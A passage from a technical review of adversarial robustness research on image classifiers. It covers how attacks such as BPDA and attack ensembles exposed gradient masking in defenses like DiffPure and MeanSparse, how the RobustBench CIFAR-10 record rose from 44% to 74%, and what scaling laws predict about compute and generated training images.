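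Later work supports the lower figures for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) used a PGD attack that computed the full gradient, recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and averaged over many random runs. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.02% and 45.83%, depending on the number of denoising steps and the sampling method. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on purification defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Its own attack works through the purification in segments to save memory and adds a loss that makes the reconstructed image less accurate.

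DiffPure's corrected score is still remarkable for a defense whose classifier was never trained on adversarial examples. But it is about the same as the score of the 2018 network from Mądry's group, and DiffPure needs far more computation per image.

Purification also looks fragile against attacks outside the norm budgets. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes smooth, large-scale changes that stay close to the statistics of natural images, so the denoiser tends to keep them. According to *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion defenses had 0.0% robust accuracy against it in three trials of 64 images each. These changes have no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, so the result is not evidence about the score at 8/255.

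### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defense, gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of the network's intermediate layers into a single classification. The idea is that one small change to the image should not fool every layer at every resolution.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defense's randomness and its method of combining layers cause severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. If they had been able to follow its gradients, most attackers would have done better against this defense than against a plain adversarially trained network.

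The re-test brought together Carlini and Tramèr with Croce and Hein, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier argument about fixed attacks. In an earlier version, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and Nikolić reported results from code with a bug that let the changes to the inputs grow to ten times the permitted size. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had evaluated the defense separately, and the corrected version contains both sets of results. An attack that exceeds the limit makes a defense look weaker than it is, so a low score is valid only if someone has measured the changes that produced it.

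### Building better ensembles automatically

All of these failures involved randomness or extra computation on each image. Several groups tried to build a stronger ensemble to find out whether AutoAttack was also too weak on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble $E$. It has a pool of candidate attacks $a$, each of which can run for different numbers of steps $t$. At every round it adds the combination with the greatest gain in success rate $Q$ per step:

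$$\frac{Q(E + \langle a,t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}$$

Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 100 images in 20 steps and 40 in 100 steps, while attack B breaks 35 in 50 steps. AutoAE first picks A with 20 steps because it breaks the most images per step, 1.5 compared with 0.7 for B and 0.4 for A with 100 steps. If B breaks ten images that the short run of A missed, it adds 0.2 images per step, while the long run of A would add 0.1, so AutoAE picks B next. It stops when no attack in the pool breaks another image or when it reaches the step limit.

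Liu and colleagues proved that the ensemble AutoAE builds reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the success rate of the best possible ensemble from the same pool with the same number of steps. An evaluation that meets this guarantee can still overstate robustness considerably. If the best ensemble would break 40 images out of 100, AutoAE might break only 26, and the model would appear 14 points more robust than it should. The proof covers only the model on which the ensemble was built.

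In practice the ensembles did much better. Liu and colleagues built one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ran them without changes on 45 leading RobustBench defenses. They matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatically built attack on 44 of the defenses, and lowered the best known robust accuracy on 29. The count of 29 includes any drop, even of one test image, so it shows that AutoAttack often misses adversarial examples but not that it misses many.

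Part of the difference between attacks comes from their code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Every attack gets the same query budget, which counts both forward and backward passes. For each network, the benchmark scores an attack by how close it comes to the best result from any attack at each perturbation size. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any size.

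Auto-PGD was among the four attacks that did consistently well in AttackBench. However, its score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, partly because of details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts. A researcher using the second library could publish a badly inflated robust accuracy despite running Auto-PGD. AttackBench ranks attacks, not defenses, so it does not change any score on RobustBench, but it does support one of AutoAttack's main selling points, that everybody runs the same code.

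### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack and AutoAE search for a harmful change within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack, like the FAB attack inside AutoAttack, searches for the smallest harmful change. Suppose the smallest changes found for four images are 3/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Robust accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 12/255. One run therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget.

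Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of such attacks with a greedy method much like AutoAE's, choosing them on 17 models and testing them on 13 others. Compared with AutoAttack at the standard budgets, the largest version, with 12,000 queries per image, lowered the test models' robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, the norm of the main leaderboards, it was 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack.

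The ℓ2 figure overstates AutoAttack's weakness because none of the 13 test models had been trained for ℓ2 robustness. The largest drop, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was for an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 alone, the two evaluations never differed by more than 0.1 points, or one image in the 1,000 tested. Under ℓ∞, the largest improvement over AutoAttack among all 30 models was half a point.

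The ranking at the standard budget therefore hardly moves. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ the order of all ten models is the same with both ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the six models with the highest scores are:

| Model | AutoAttack at 8/255 | New ensemble at 8/255 | Score over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.9% | 83.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.8% | 83.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 66.5% | 66.7% | 87.7 |
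| Xu and colleagues | 64.8% | 64.7% | 79.5 |
| Pang and colleagues | 62.5% | 62.6% | 81.7 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 61.9% | 61.9% | 78.0 |

The last column does change the order, moving Gowal's model from third to first and Pang's above Xu's. It compares the area under a model's curve with the area for a hypothetical model that, on each image, is as robust as the best of the 20 real ones. Scionis and colleagues also re-ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the range, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

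Some of this movement is unavoidable, because rankings at tiny budgets mostly follow clean accuracy. The area score is also partly arbitrary, since it gives weight to budgets far above the standard one, where no one claimed robustness. Still, a lead at 8/255 may not hold at 4/255 or 12/255, so a reader who cares about those budgets needs the curve.

The new ensembles would not have exposed the weaknesses of the defenses from the first half of this period. They contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not reliably evaluate models with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, for such models.

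### A defense paper from September 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, propose a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours. They first train it to predict one altered view of an image from another, then on labels, without adversarial examples. Training took 358 times less computation than for the adversarially trained models they cite. They describe AutoAttack as the standard tool and report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the 75.28% they list for MeanSparse, a leading adversarially trained entry on RobustBench.

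The two figures come from different tests. Their network starts its oscillators in random states, so they used AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which they describe as containing only two forms of Auto-PGD. They call this evaluation adaptive, and it does account for randomness, but they report no attack designed for the oscillators, such as averaging gradients over the intermediate states, the method that broke Shi's defense.

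They ran several other attacks as checks:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack for randomized models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack did worse than the white-box attacks, as it should if the gradients are useful. In the last row, however, adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network, without access to the oscillators, worked better than every attack with full access. Under the 2019 checklist, this is strong evidence of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. They still report 76.63% as their headline figure, even though their own results show that robust accuracy is at most 70.59%.

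They could have run a harder test without inventing a new attack. They also trained a version without random starting states, which scored 76.81%, and the standard AutoAttack, with all four attacks, can be run on that version.

Their comparison with other defenses has a similar problem. They list DiffPure at 71.29% and write that Croce's group and Lee and Kim both recommended the AutoAttack protocol for randomized models. But Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT instead, and measured DiffPure at 46.84% with it.

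## 2018 to 2026: how the top CIFAR-10 score rose from 44% to 75%

MeanSparse, the defense that Habibi and colleagues chose for comparison, has the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench's main leaderboard, which ranks CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It scored 75.28%, up from 44.04% for the 2018 network from Mądry's group. The last 1.5 points of that rise disappeared under a closer test. The table shows the main steps, with the scores and networks that RobustBench lists.

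| Model | Year | Network | Images added to the training set | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real, unlabelled | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real, unlabelled | 66.58% |
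| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to Bartoldson's network | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 75.28%, later 73.10% |

WideResNet is a family of image classifiers. The first number in a model's name is its number of layers, and the second is how many times wider those layers are than in the basic version. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, so WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10.

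All of these models use adversarial training. Rice's network never led the leaderboard, because Carmon's had already scored higher, but it was the best model trained without added images in Croce and Hein's original re-test.

### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues studied long runs of adversarial training and found a problem they called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the size of the weight updates, then falls for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The network is learning to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images, and this resistance carries over less and less to new images. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off.

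Their remedy was to set aside some training images, attack them with PGD at regular intervals during training, and keep the weights that did best. They found that plain adversarial training stopped at the right moment matched nearly all the more elaborate variants proposed since 2018. One variant, usually called TRADES, came from the paper whose method won the 2018 competition. The board lists TRADES at 53.08%, close to Rice's 53.42%.

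Rice's network is also twice as wide as the one from Mądry's group, so early stopping does not explain its whole nine-point lead. But TRADES scored about 53% with the same WideResNet-34-10 that Mądry's group used, so the extra width was not necessary to reach that score.

### Unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving the network more images. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and they picked about 500,000 more images from it that resembled the ten classes. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label the new images, and then ran adversarial training on the old and new images together.

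The labels were sometimes wrong, but this matters less with the TRADES loss, which has two parts:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first part is the usual loss on the unmodified image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ stands for the network's probabilities for the ten classes, and KL measures how far these probabilities move when an attacker changes the image. For example, if the network gives a picture 90% cat and the attacker can push this down to 40%, the second part is large. The second part does not contain the label $y$, so training on an image with a wrong label, or none, can still make the network's answers more stable. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight stability gets relative to clean accuracy.

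Carmon's network reached 59.53% robust accuracy, six points above Rice's, with about a fifth as many weights. Croce and colleagues later wrote that training on extra data, often this same set of images, clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy.

### Separating recipe, size and data

In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind raised the record to 65.88%. They used the TRADES loss and added images like Carmon's, but tuned many of the details, such as the proportion of added images in each batch. They also replaced the ReLU units, whose gradient jumps at zero, with a smooth alternative that gives the attack inside adversarial training more useful gradients.

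Gowal's group entered several models that differ in only one respect. With Carmon's and Rice's entries, the late-2020 copy of RobustBench therefore allows an unusually clean comparison:

| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, from Carmon's to Gowal's | WideResNet-28-10, added images | 59.53% → 62.80% | +3.27 |
| Network, from WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | Gowal's recipe, added images | 62.80% → 65.88% | +3.08 |
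| Added images removed | Gowal's recipe, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% → 57.20% | −8.68 |
| Recipe, from Rice's to Gowal's | WideResNet-34-20, no added images | 53.42% → 56.86% | +3.44 |
| Network, from WideResNet-34-20 to 70-16 | Gowal's recipe, no added images | 56.86% → 57.20% | +0.34 |

The better recipe raises robust accuracy by a little over three points, with or without the added images. The added images raise it by more than the recipe and the larger network combined. Removing them also lowers the large network's clean accuracy from 91.10% to 85.29%.

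The three effects can't simply be added together. Another method from 2020, adversarial weight perturbation, scored 56.17% without added images on WideResNet-34-10 and 60.04% with them on the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10. The images added about four points there, less than half of what they added for Gowal's large network. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large network benefits more from extra images. Large networks can memorise a small training set more easily, which would help explain this. The small gain in the last row fits too, although WideResNet-70-16 has only about 1.4 times as many weights as WideResNet-34-20.

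Of the nearly 22 points between the network from Mądry's group and Gowal's best model, 13 can be had without a single added image.

### Augmentation with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues, a group that overlapped with Gowal's, reached 66.58% in March 2021 with a network of the same size by combining two known techniques.

The first is weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training is updating, the trainer keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ and uses the average as the final model:

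$$\bar\theta \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates. The model makes different mistakes at different points in training, and averaging cancels some of them out. The second technique, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in the same proportion. If a piece of a dog picture covers 30% of a cat picture, the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog.

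Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with stronger augmentation (altering the training images for variety) had mostly given disappointing results. Rebuffi's group found that CutMix helps when combined with weight averaging. They argue that averaging works best over a long stretch of training in which successive versions of the network perform about equally well. In ordinary adversarial training that stretch is short, because robust overfitting begins soon after the network's performance peaks. CutMix delays the overfitting, so there are more good versions to average.

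The gain over Gowal's model was 0.70 points, or 70 of the 10,000 test images. This was small compared with earlier gains, probably because the added real images had already reduced overfitting. The record then stood for about two years.

### Generated images

The next large gain came from training on images generated by diffusion models, which DiffPure had used to clean test images. Researchers fit a diffusion model to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generate a large number of new images, label them, and run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. The finished classifier is an ordinary network without randomness or extra steps at test time, so the leaderboard can rank it.

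Rebuffi's group had already done this with a million images. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million later in 2021, and Wang and colleagues used 50 million from a newer and better diffusion model in 2023. Each group trained the same two sizes of network, so the steps can be compared. The scores are from RobustBench.

| Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain from the larger network |
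|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million generated (Rebuffi) | 60.75% | 64.25% | 3.50 |
| real, unlabelled (Gowal, 2020) | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.08 |
| 100 million generated (Gowal, 2021) | 63.44% | 66.11% | 2.67 |
| 20 million or 50 million generated (Wang) | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.38 |

In each row, the larger network had seven times as many weights and scored about three points higher. In the last row, the smaller network was trained on 20 million images and the larger one on 50 million, so part of that gain may come from the extra images.

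The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. Wang's group used half as many images as Gowal's for the large network and a fifth as many for the small one, and scored about four points higher with both. Their title, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, credits the generator. The groups' training schedules also differed, which may account for some of the gain.

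Generated images help even though the generator has seen only the 50,000 training images and can't add information beyond what is in those images and the assumptions built into the generator. Adversarial training overfits because the network sees the same images over and over. With 50 million generated images, the network rarely sees the same one often enough to memorise it, and the generated images apparently fill the space between the training images well enough for the network to learn from them.

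Peng and colleagues also used 50 million generated images, but they changed the network. They compared design choices under adversarial training, such as how to divide the layers among the network's stages and how to process the image in the first layers, and combined the best ones in a modified WideResNet. It scored 71.07%, 0.38 points more than Wang's. This small difference of 38 images is still far more than AutoAttack's randomness could explain, but training the same network twice from different starting weights can also shift its score a little.

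Changing the loss raised accuracy by about as much. In 2024, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images and a "decoupled" variant of the KL divergence term reached 67.73%, 0.42 points more than Wang's model.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues increased both the network size and the number of generated images, training a WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million of them. To decide how to allocate their computation, they first fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the training run. The model reached 73.71%, 2.64 points above Peng's. Their smaller WideResNet-82-8 has under a third as many weights as a WideResNet-70-16 but reached 71.59%, ahead of both Wang's and Peng's large networks. It was trained with six times as many generated images as those networks, which probably accounts for much of its lead.

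### The "extra data" column

Because extra data gives such an advantage, Croce and colleagues added a leaderboard column that marks its use, so readers can compare methods trained on the same images. Carmon's model, the 2020 record by Gowal's group and the 2021 record by Rebuffi's group all have a tick in this column.

Models trained on generated images have a cross in the extra-data column instead. This was already the case in 2021, when the third-ranked model was a network that Rebuffi's group had trained with a million synthetic images. A note under its title gave the number of images, but the column marked it as using no extra data. The convention makes sense if "extra" means information from outside the dataset, since a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds none, unlike real images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

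Filtering the board for models without extra data no longer shows which training method is best, because the column doesn't count generated images as extra data. Bartoldson's network, trained on 6,000 generated images for every original one, has a cross, while Carmon's, trained on ten added real images for every original, has a tick. The models at the top of the filtered list are the ones with the most and best generated images. All of the ten highest-ranked models on the board depend on generated images, either directly or through a network they build on. The best model that used only real added images is from Rebuffi's group, in 11th place.

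Among the models with a cross and no note about synthetic images, the highest score is 58.09%, for a WideResNet-34-20 from a 2024 paper on filtering the training data. Gowal's group had reached 57.20% under the same conditions in October 2020. So in about four years the top score without added images rose by less than one point, while the overall top score rose by almost eight.

The 50,000 training images alone may allow a higher score than this. Researchers had little reason to train a very large network without generated images once these were known to help, since the board did not count them as extra data. Still, the record strongly suggests that new images and more computation produced most of the progress after 2020. Better training methods had contributed a lot before then.

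The leaderboard doesn't apply this convention quite consistently either. Both CIFAR-10 entries for MeanSparse are marked as using extra data, although MeanSparse adds no images and the networks it starts from are marked as not using any.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is a modification that Amini and colleagues introduced in June 2024. It needs no new adversarial training, since it changes a network that someone has already trained. A WideResNet computes many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. For each channel, MeanSparse measures the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values over the training images. It then inserts a small operator in front of the activation function:

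$$s(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the width of the band in which values are replaced by the mean. If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and the band runs from 0.37 to 0.43, values of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.42 all become 0.40, and a value of 0.50 stays as it is. The idea is that values close to the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can make tiny changes to them across many channels that add up to a wrong answer. Removing those changes should hurt the attacker more than the classifier.

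The first results seemed to support this. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08% on Peng's network and from 73.71% to 75.28% on Bartoldson's. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points both times. On ImageNet, the developers reported an increase from 59.56% to 59.64%, a difference of four images if they used RobustBench's set of 5,000.

This operator will look suspicious to anyone who has read about the defenses broken in 2018, because its derivative is zero inside the band, as with a defense that rounds pixel values. An attack that follows the true gradient therefore gets no signal that raising a value from 0.42 to 0.44 would make the output jump from 0.40 to 0.44. The gradient of the whole network is not zero, because many other values lie outside their bands, so the model doesn't break RobustBench's rule against zero gradients.

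MeanSparse is added to the most robust networks available, and its claim of a record was based on AutoAttack. The question was whether the extra one or two points were real. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which gives some protection against gradient masking but, on strongly robust networks, rarely finds adversarial examples that the other attacks miss. AutoAttack's automatic warning did not go off for MeanSparse.

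The obvious test is BPDA, which ignores the operator when computing gradients. RobustBench now lists results for both versions of Auto-PGD run with BPDA. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate table for that dataset.

| Dataset | Underlying network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
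| CIFAR-10 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the gain disappears, and the modified network is slightly less robust than the original, by 0.61, 2.13 and 0.42 points. The comparison slightly disadvantages MeanSparse, because the modified networks were tested against an additional attack and the originals were not. But the originals lack the MeanSparse operator, so BPDA would have nothing to correct in them. On Wang's CIFAR-100 network, another new attack, MALT, lowered the score by just one image in 10,000.

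The scores end up below the originals, perhaps because the jumps at the edges of the band slightly help an attacker who knows about them, much as they did with k-winners-take-all. I would not read too much into this difference, but it seems clear that MeanSparse's advantage was gradient masking. The board's note does not identify who ran the test, whereas the notes for several other models, such as MixedNUTS, attribute the lower figure to the developers' own evaluation.

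This was the second time that an addition to a leading network produced a false record. In 2021, Kang and colleagues added a block based on a differential equation to Rebuffi's network, which had scored 66.58%, and AutoAttack measured the new model's robust accuracy at 71.28%. If that figure had been right, their model would have led the board until 2024. Adversarial examples made on Rebuffi's network reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the network it was built on. In Kang's case, the board does mark AutoAttack's figure as potentially unreliable.

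### The board in 2026

RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, not by their AutoAttack score. In April 2026, Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16 was therefore first with 73.71%, and MeanSparse was second with 73.10%. The leading network misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when AutoAttack can change them by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, Wang's network similarly ranks ahead of its MeanSparse version.

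None of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list is newer than 2024, so a new method last changed the top of the list that year. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also found 98 models in July 2026, when it compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers. MeanSparse was demoted after 2024, but the leaderboard doesn't date its corrections.

The leaderboard may have stalled because researchers ran out of easy improvements, moved on to other problems, or stopped submitting models. The maintainers may also be doing less. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code library had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The website has its own repository, though, so this is weak evidence about the leaderboard itself. Because the leaderboard lists only submitted models, better ones may exist elsewhere.

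Researchers have been slow to adopt the corrected score for MeanSparse. Bunzel's paper uses the AutoAttack column and so calls MeanSparse the most robust model in the track, with 75.28%. In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues used the same figure as the score their own defense had to beat. Under the 2019 checklist, researchers should cite the corrected score in such comparisons, and it is listed in the column next to the AutoAttack score.

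## 2023 to 2026: what higher scores cost in compute and clean accuracy

The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard processed 500 million images during training, although the dataset has only 50,000 training images. One could object that recent gains were incremental and came from well-funded laboratories spending more on training. Two partly overlapping research groups tested this objection by training hundreds of networks and fitting formulas to the results. In July 2026, Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose.

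### The price of a training step

In ordinary training, the network makes one forward pass per image and one backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation. An image therefore costs about as much as three forward passes. The recipe behind the recent records, which combines the TRADES loss with a 10-step PGD attack, costs nine times as much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the equivalent of 27 forward passes:

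| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Classify the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Run 10 PGD steps, each a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that skips the weights | 20 |
| Classify the clean and the altered image for the loss | 2 |
| Run the backward pass for both images to update the weights | 4 |

Training a network with $N$ weights on $D$ images, counting repeats, takes about $7822\,N D$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications). This formula was never off by more than 1% in the experiments by Bartoldson's group. The record network has 366 million weights, so its training took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. That is a lot for sorting 32×32 images into ten classes, but the rule of thumb the group uses for language models gives about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, or 28 times as much, for Llama 7B, a small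 language model from 2023.

### More compute with known recipes

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They varied six things:

- the size of the WideResNet (four sizes, from 36 to 266 million weights)
- the activation function (ReLU or a smoother one)
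- the loss (TRADES or plain adversarial training)
- the number of attack steps during training (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10)
- the schedule (100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging)
- the data (with or without a million generated images)

These choices allow exactly 320 combinations. Debenedetti's group then divided the runs into 19 ranges of compute, took the best AutoAttack score in each range, and fitted a power law:

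$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Robust accuracy grows with compute raised to the power 0.01, so doubling the compute turns 60% into 60.4%. Ten times the compute gives 61.4%, and a hundred times gives 62.8%. The electricity bill grows with an exponent of 0.95, so the tenfold run costs about nine times as much. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this slow gain in accuracy with the much faster improvement that earlier studies found for standard training, though they did not train standard networks themselves.

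They also fitted a second model that predicts a network's robust accuracy from its settings, and it predicted well on runs not used to fit it. Its most useful inputs were whether the training set included generated images, the loss, and the number of weights. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference when the training set had no generated images. With generated images, those choices mattered less, network size mattered more, and extra compute raised robust accuracy considerably more.

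A weakness of the study is that the best of its 320 networks reached only 60.14% robust accuracy, about eleven points below the record at the time. When Debenedetti's group copied a training recipe for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, they got 59.92%, and rechecking the code and settings did not close the gap. They concluded that such recipes may be sensitive to small details. They also ran each combination only once, so they could not estimate the random variation between runs.

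The 2024 record allows a rough check of the power law. If an epoch has the usual 50,000 images, Bartoldson's network took about 34 times as much compute as that copy of Gowal's recipe. The law predicts a robust accuracy of about 62%, or 66% if the starting point is Gowal's own result, but the network scored 73.71%. Debenedetti and colleagues were right that more compute alone brings little, but Bartoldson's network also trained on better generated images, and on 300 million different ones instead of one million.

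Their FLOP counts leave out the compute used to make the images. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* reports that training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 can take 30 hours on one graphics processor, while adversarial training of a small ResNet-18 takes about 4 hours on another type. For small networks, training the generator can therefore take more compute than training the classifier, at least for whoever trains it first, since other researchers can reuse the images. For large networks the generator adds little, since a single long training run took Debenedetti's group more than 16 days on four processors.

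### Network size, number of images and image quality

Bartoldson's group trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and nearly always used each image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. To get worse images, they gave the same diffusion model fewer steps to remove the noise, which raised its FID from 1.82 with 20 steps to 35.54 with 5. The best generator reached 1.65.

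They fitted three different formulas. The most useful one for explaining the results gives the loss on attacked test images as a sum of three terms, where $q$ is the FID:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+q)^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so more compute does not reduce it. The fitted exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal (0.24 and 0.23), so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

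Earlier groups had wasted compute on poorly chosen network sizes. Wang and colleagues set the 2023 record of 70.69% with 267 million weights, which was too large for their compute budget according to all three formulas. A network with 79 million weights can process 3.4 times as many images for the same number of FLOPs. Bartoldson's group trained its smaller network, which is that size, on the same budget as Wang's and scored 71.59%. The group also matched Wang's score with 20% fewer training FLOPs. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

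Using more compute then raised the score to 73.71%. About 0.9 of the three points that Bartoldson's group added to Wang's record came from allocating the same amount of compute better. The group also trained a network on generated images and none of the original CIFAR-10 images, and it scored 71.7%, which also beats Wang's network.

Researchers have since reported other gains that do not depend on more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a method that uses a diffusion model's internal representations, as well as its images, during adversarial training. The paper reports consistent improvements in the developers' own tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests used training sets with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images.

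### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues published their fitted constants, so anyone can extrapolate. The constants are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\epsilon=0.16$ and $\zeta=-0.28$, and the conversion from loss to robust accuracy is $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. For the record network, with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

$$L \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

which gives a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The formula's accuracies refer to a 40-step PGD attack, which usually leaves a network about a point higher than AutoAttack does, so the near-perfect match with 73.71% is partly luck.

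The third term accounts for four fifths of the loss, and more compute can reduce only the remaining fifth. In each row of the table, the network and the number of images are multiplied by the same factor.

| Compute, compared with the record run | Weights | Images processed | Robust accuracy with the best generated images (FID 1.65) | Robust accuracy with perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
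| 1× | 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| 100× | 3.7 billion | 5 billion | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| 10,000× | 37 billion | 50 billion | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Increasing compute a hundredfold adds about four points, and so does replacing the generated images with perfect ones at no extra compute. This supports the objection as far as pure scaling is concerned, since four points don't justify a hundred times the compute. But it also shows that researchers could aim for better generators, which would take less compute. Perfect images would be as good as an unlimited supply of new CIFAR-10 photographs, which no generator built from 50,000 images is likely to provide, so the right-hand column is more of a limit than a forecast.

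Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The same hardware would finish the record run in a little over two minutes. The 3,000-year figure is imprecise because predicted accuracy barely rises with compute at that scale. Their formula, with its published constants, gives 88.7% at $10^{30}$ FLOPs and 87.4% at about 1/700 of that, so a small error in any constant would change the required time by a large factor.

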